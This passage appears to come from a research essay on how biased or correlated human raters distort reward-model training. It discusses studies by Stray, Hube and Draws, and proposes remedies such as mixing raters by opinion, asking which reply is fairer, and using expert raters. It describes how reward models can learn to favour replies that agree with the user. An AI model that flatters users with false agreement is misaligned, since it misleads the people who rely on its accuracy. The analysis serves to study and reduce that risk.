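If 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average moves by three points. Collecting more labels from the same kind of raters doesn't reduce this shift. If raters work in groups with similar conditions, the extra labels also add less information than independent labels would. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with an intraclass correlation of .1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

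Checking a reward model against choices that developers set aside doesn't help either if the same pool of raters made those choices. A model that has learned the pool's bias will predict them better than one that hasn't.

The paper is a proposal with no data from strained raters, and its methods would need to change to detect bias from raters' opinions. It suggests looking for choices that drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. A rater's belief that lightning never strikes twice doesn't change during a session, so drift wouldn't reveal it. To find this bias, developers have to compare raters who hold different beliefs or check their choices against an outside source such as a reference work.

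### Different raters and different instructions

The ratings collected by Stray and colleagues suggest that the political mix of raters can change which reply wins. If half the raters come from each side of an issue, one-sided replies average about 0.61 and the two-sided reply gets 0.69. If all the raters are liberal, the liberal reply wins with 0.75. On these averages, a partisan reply beats the two-sided one only when more than about 78% of raters are on its side. Raters scored each reply on its own, so they might choose differently when comparing replies directly. Opinion also differed by issue. On abortion, for example, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for two-sided replies than for replies on their own side.

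Developers would have to recruit raters by opinion to get this benefit. In the same study, age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little or no detectable effect on approval, and most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A pool of raters could resemble the national population demographically and still favor one side heavily on an issue such as school vouchers.

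Mixing raters with different opinions works only under independent labelling, where raters judge replies to prompts they didn't write. When raters judge replies to their own prompts, a more varied pool gives the reward model more examples of opposing views that both won approval, so "agree with the user" predicts their choices better. A mixed pool also doesn't help with a myth that people on every side believe, or with raters who think an assistant should back its user.

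Hube and colleagues suggest two other remedies, making workers aware of their biases and giving less weight to strongly biased workers, but they had not yet tested either. On factual questions, the second remedy could give less weight to workers who are well informed. A meteorologist's beliefs about lightning predict every choice they make about it, which looks like extreme bias if the researcher only compares opinions with choices. It would be safer to identify biased raters from contested questions, where neither side is simply correct.

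According to *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding*, earlier research found that workers with strong opinions give biased labels. *In Crowd Veritas* reports that workers with moderate political views and moderate self-confidence often judge the truth of statements better, while very confident workers tend to be more biased. Choosing moderate raters might therefore reduce the tendency to favor replies that match their own opinions, though moderates can also share popular errors. This fits the finding that similarity attracts people more when they hold an opinion firmly.

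The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of raters. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues approved of two-sided replies somewhat less than of replies on their own side, but rated both almost equally fair, differing by at most two points on average. Asking raters which reply is fairer might therefore remove much of the reward for taking their side. That question wouldn't suit factual topics, where a reply that gives equal space to the lightning myth and the truth might seem very fair. For those topics, developers could ask which reply is more accurate and give raters time to check.

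*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, lists 12 points for spotting task features that could trigger biases such as anchoring or favouring evidence for what one already believes. The researchers note that these biases usually go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A checklist can prompt developers to look, but they can only find out whether new instructions reduce the preference for agreement by testing them on randomly chosen raters.

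Expert raters should help most with errors that other people fail to notice, such as the danger in the two-metre reply. Expertise helps less on questions that divide a field, as when the parapsychologists and sceptics judged the telepathy experiment by its result. An expert may also choose the gentler reply out of sympathy for the user, even knowing that it is wrong.

The experiment could easily include experts. Meteorologists and tax lawyers could judge the same replies about lightning and tax law. If knowledge helps raters reject false agreement, each group should reject it more often in its own field. If experts are just more careful people, both groups should reject it more often than ordinary raters do in both fields.
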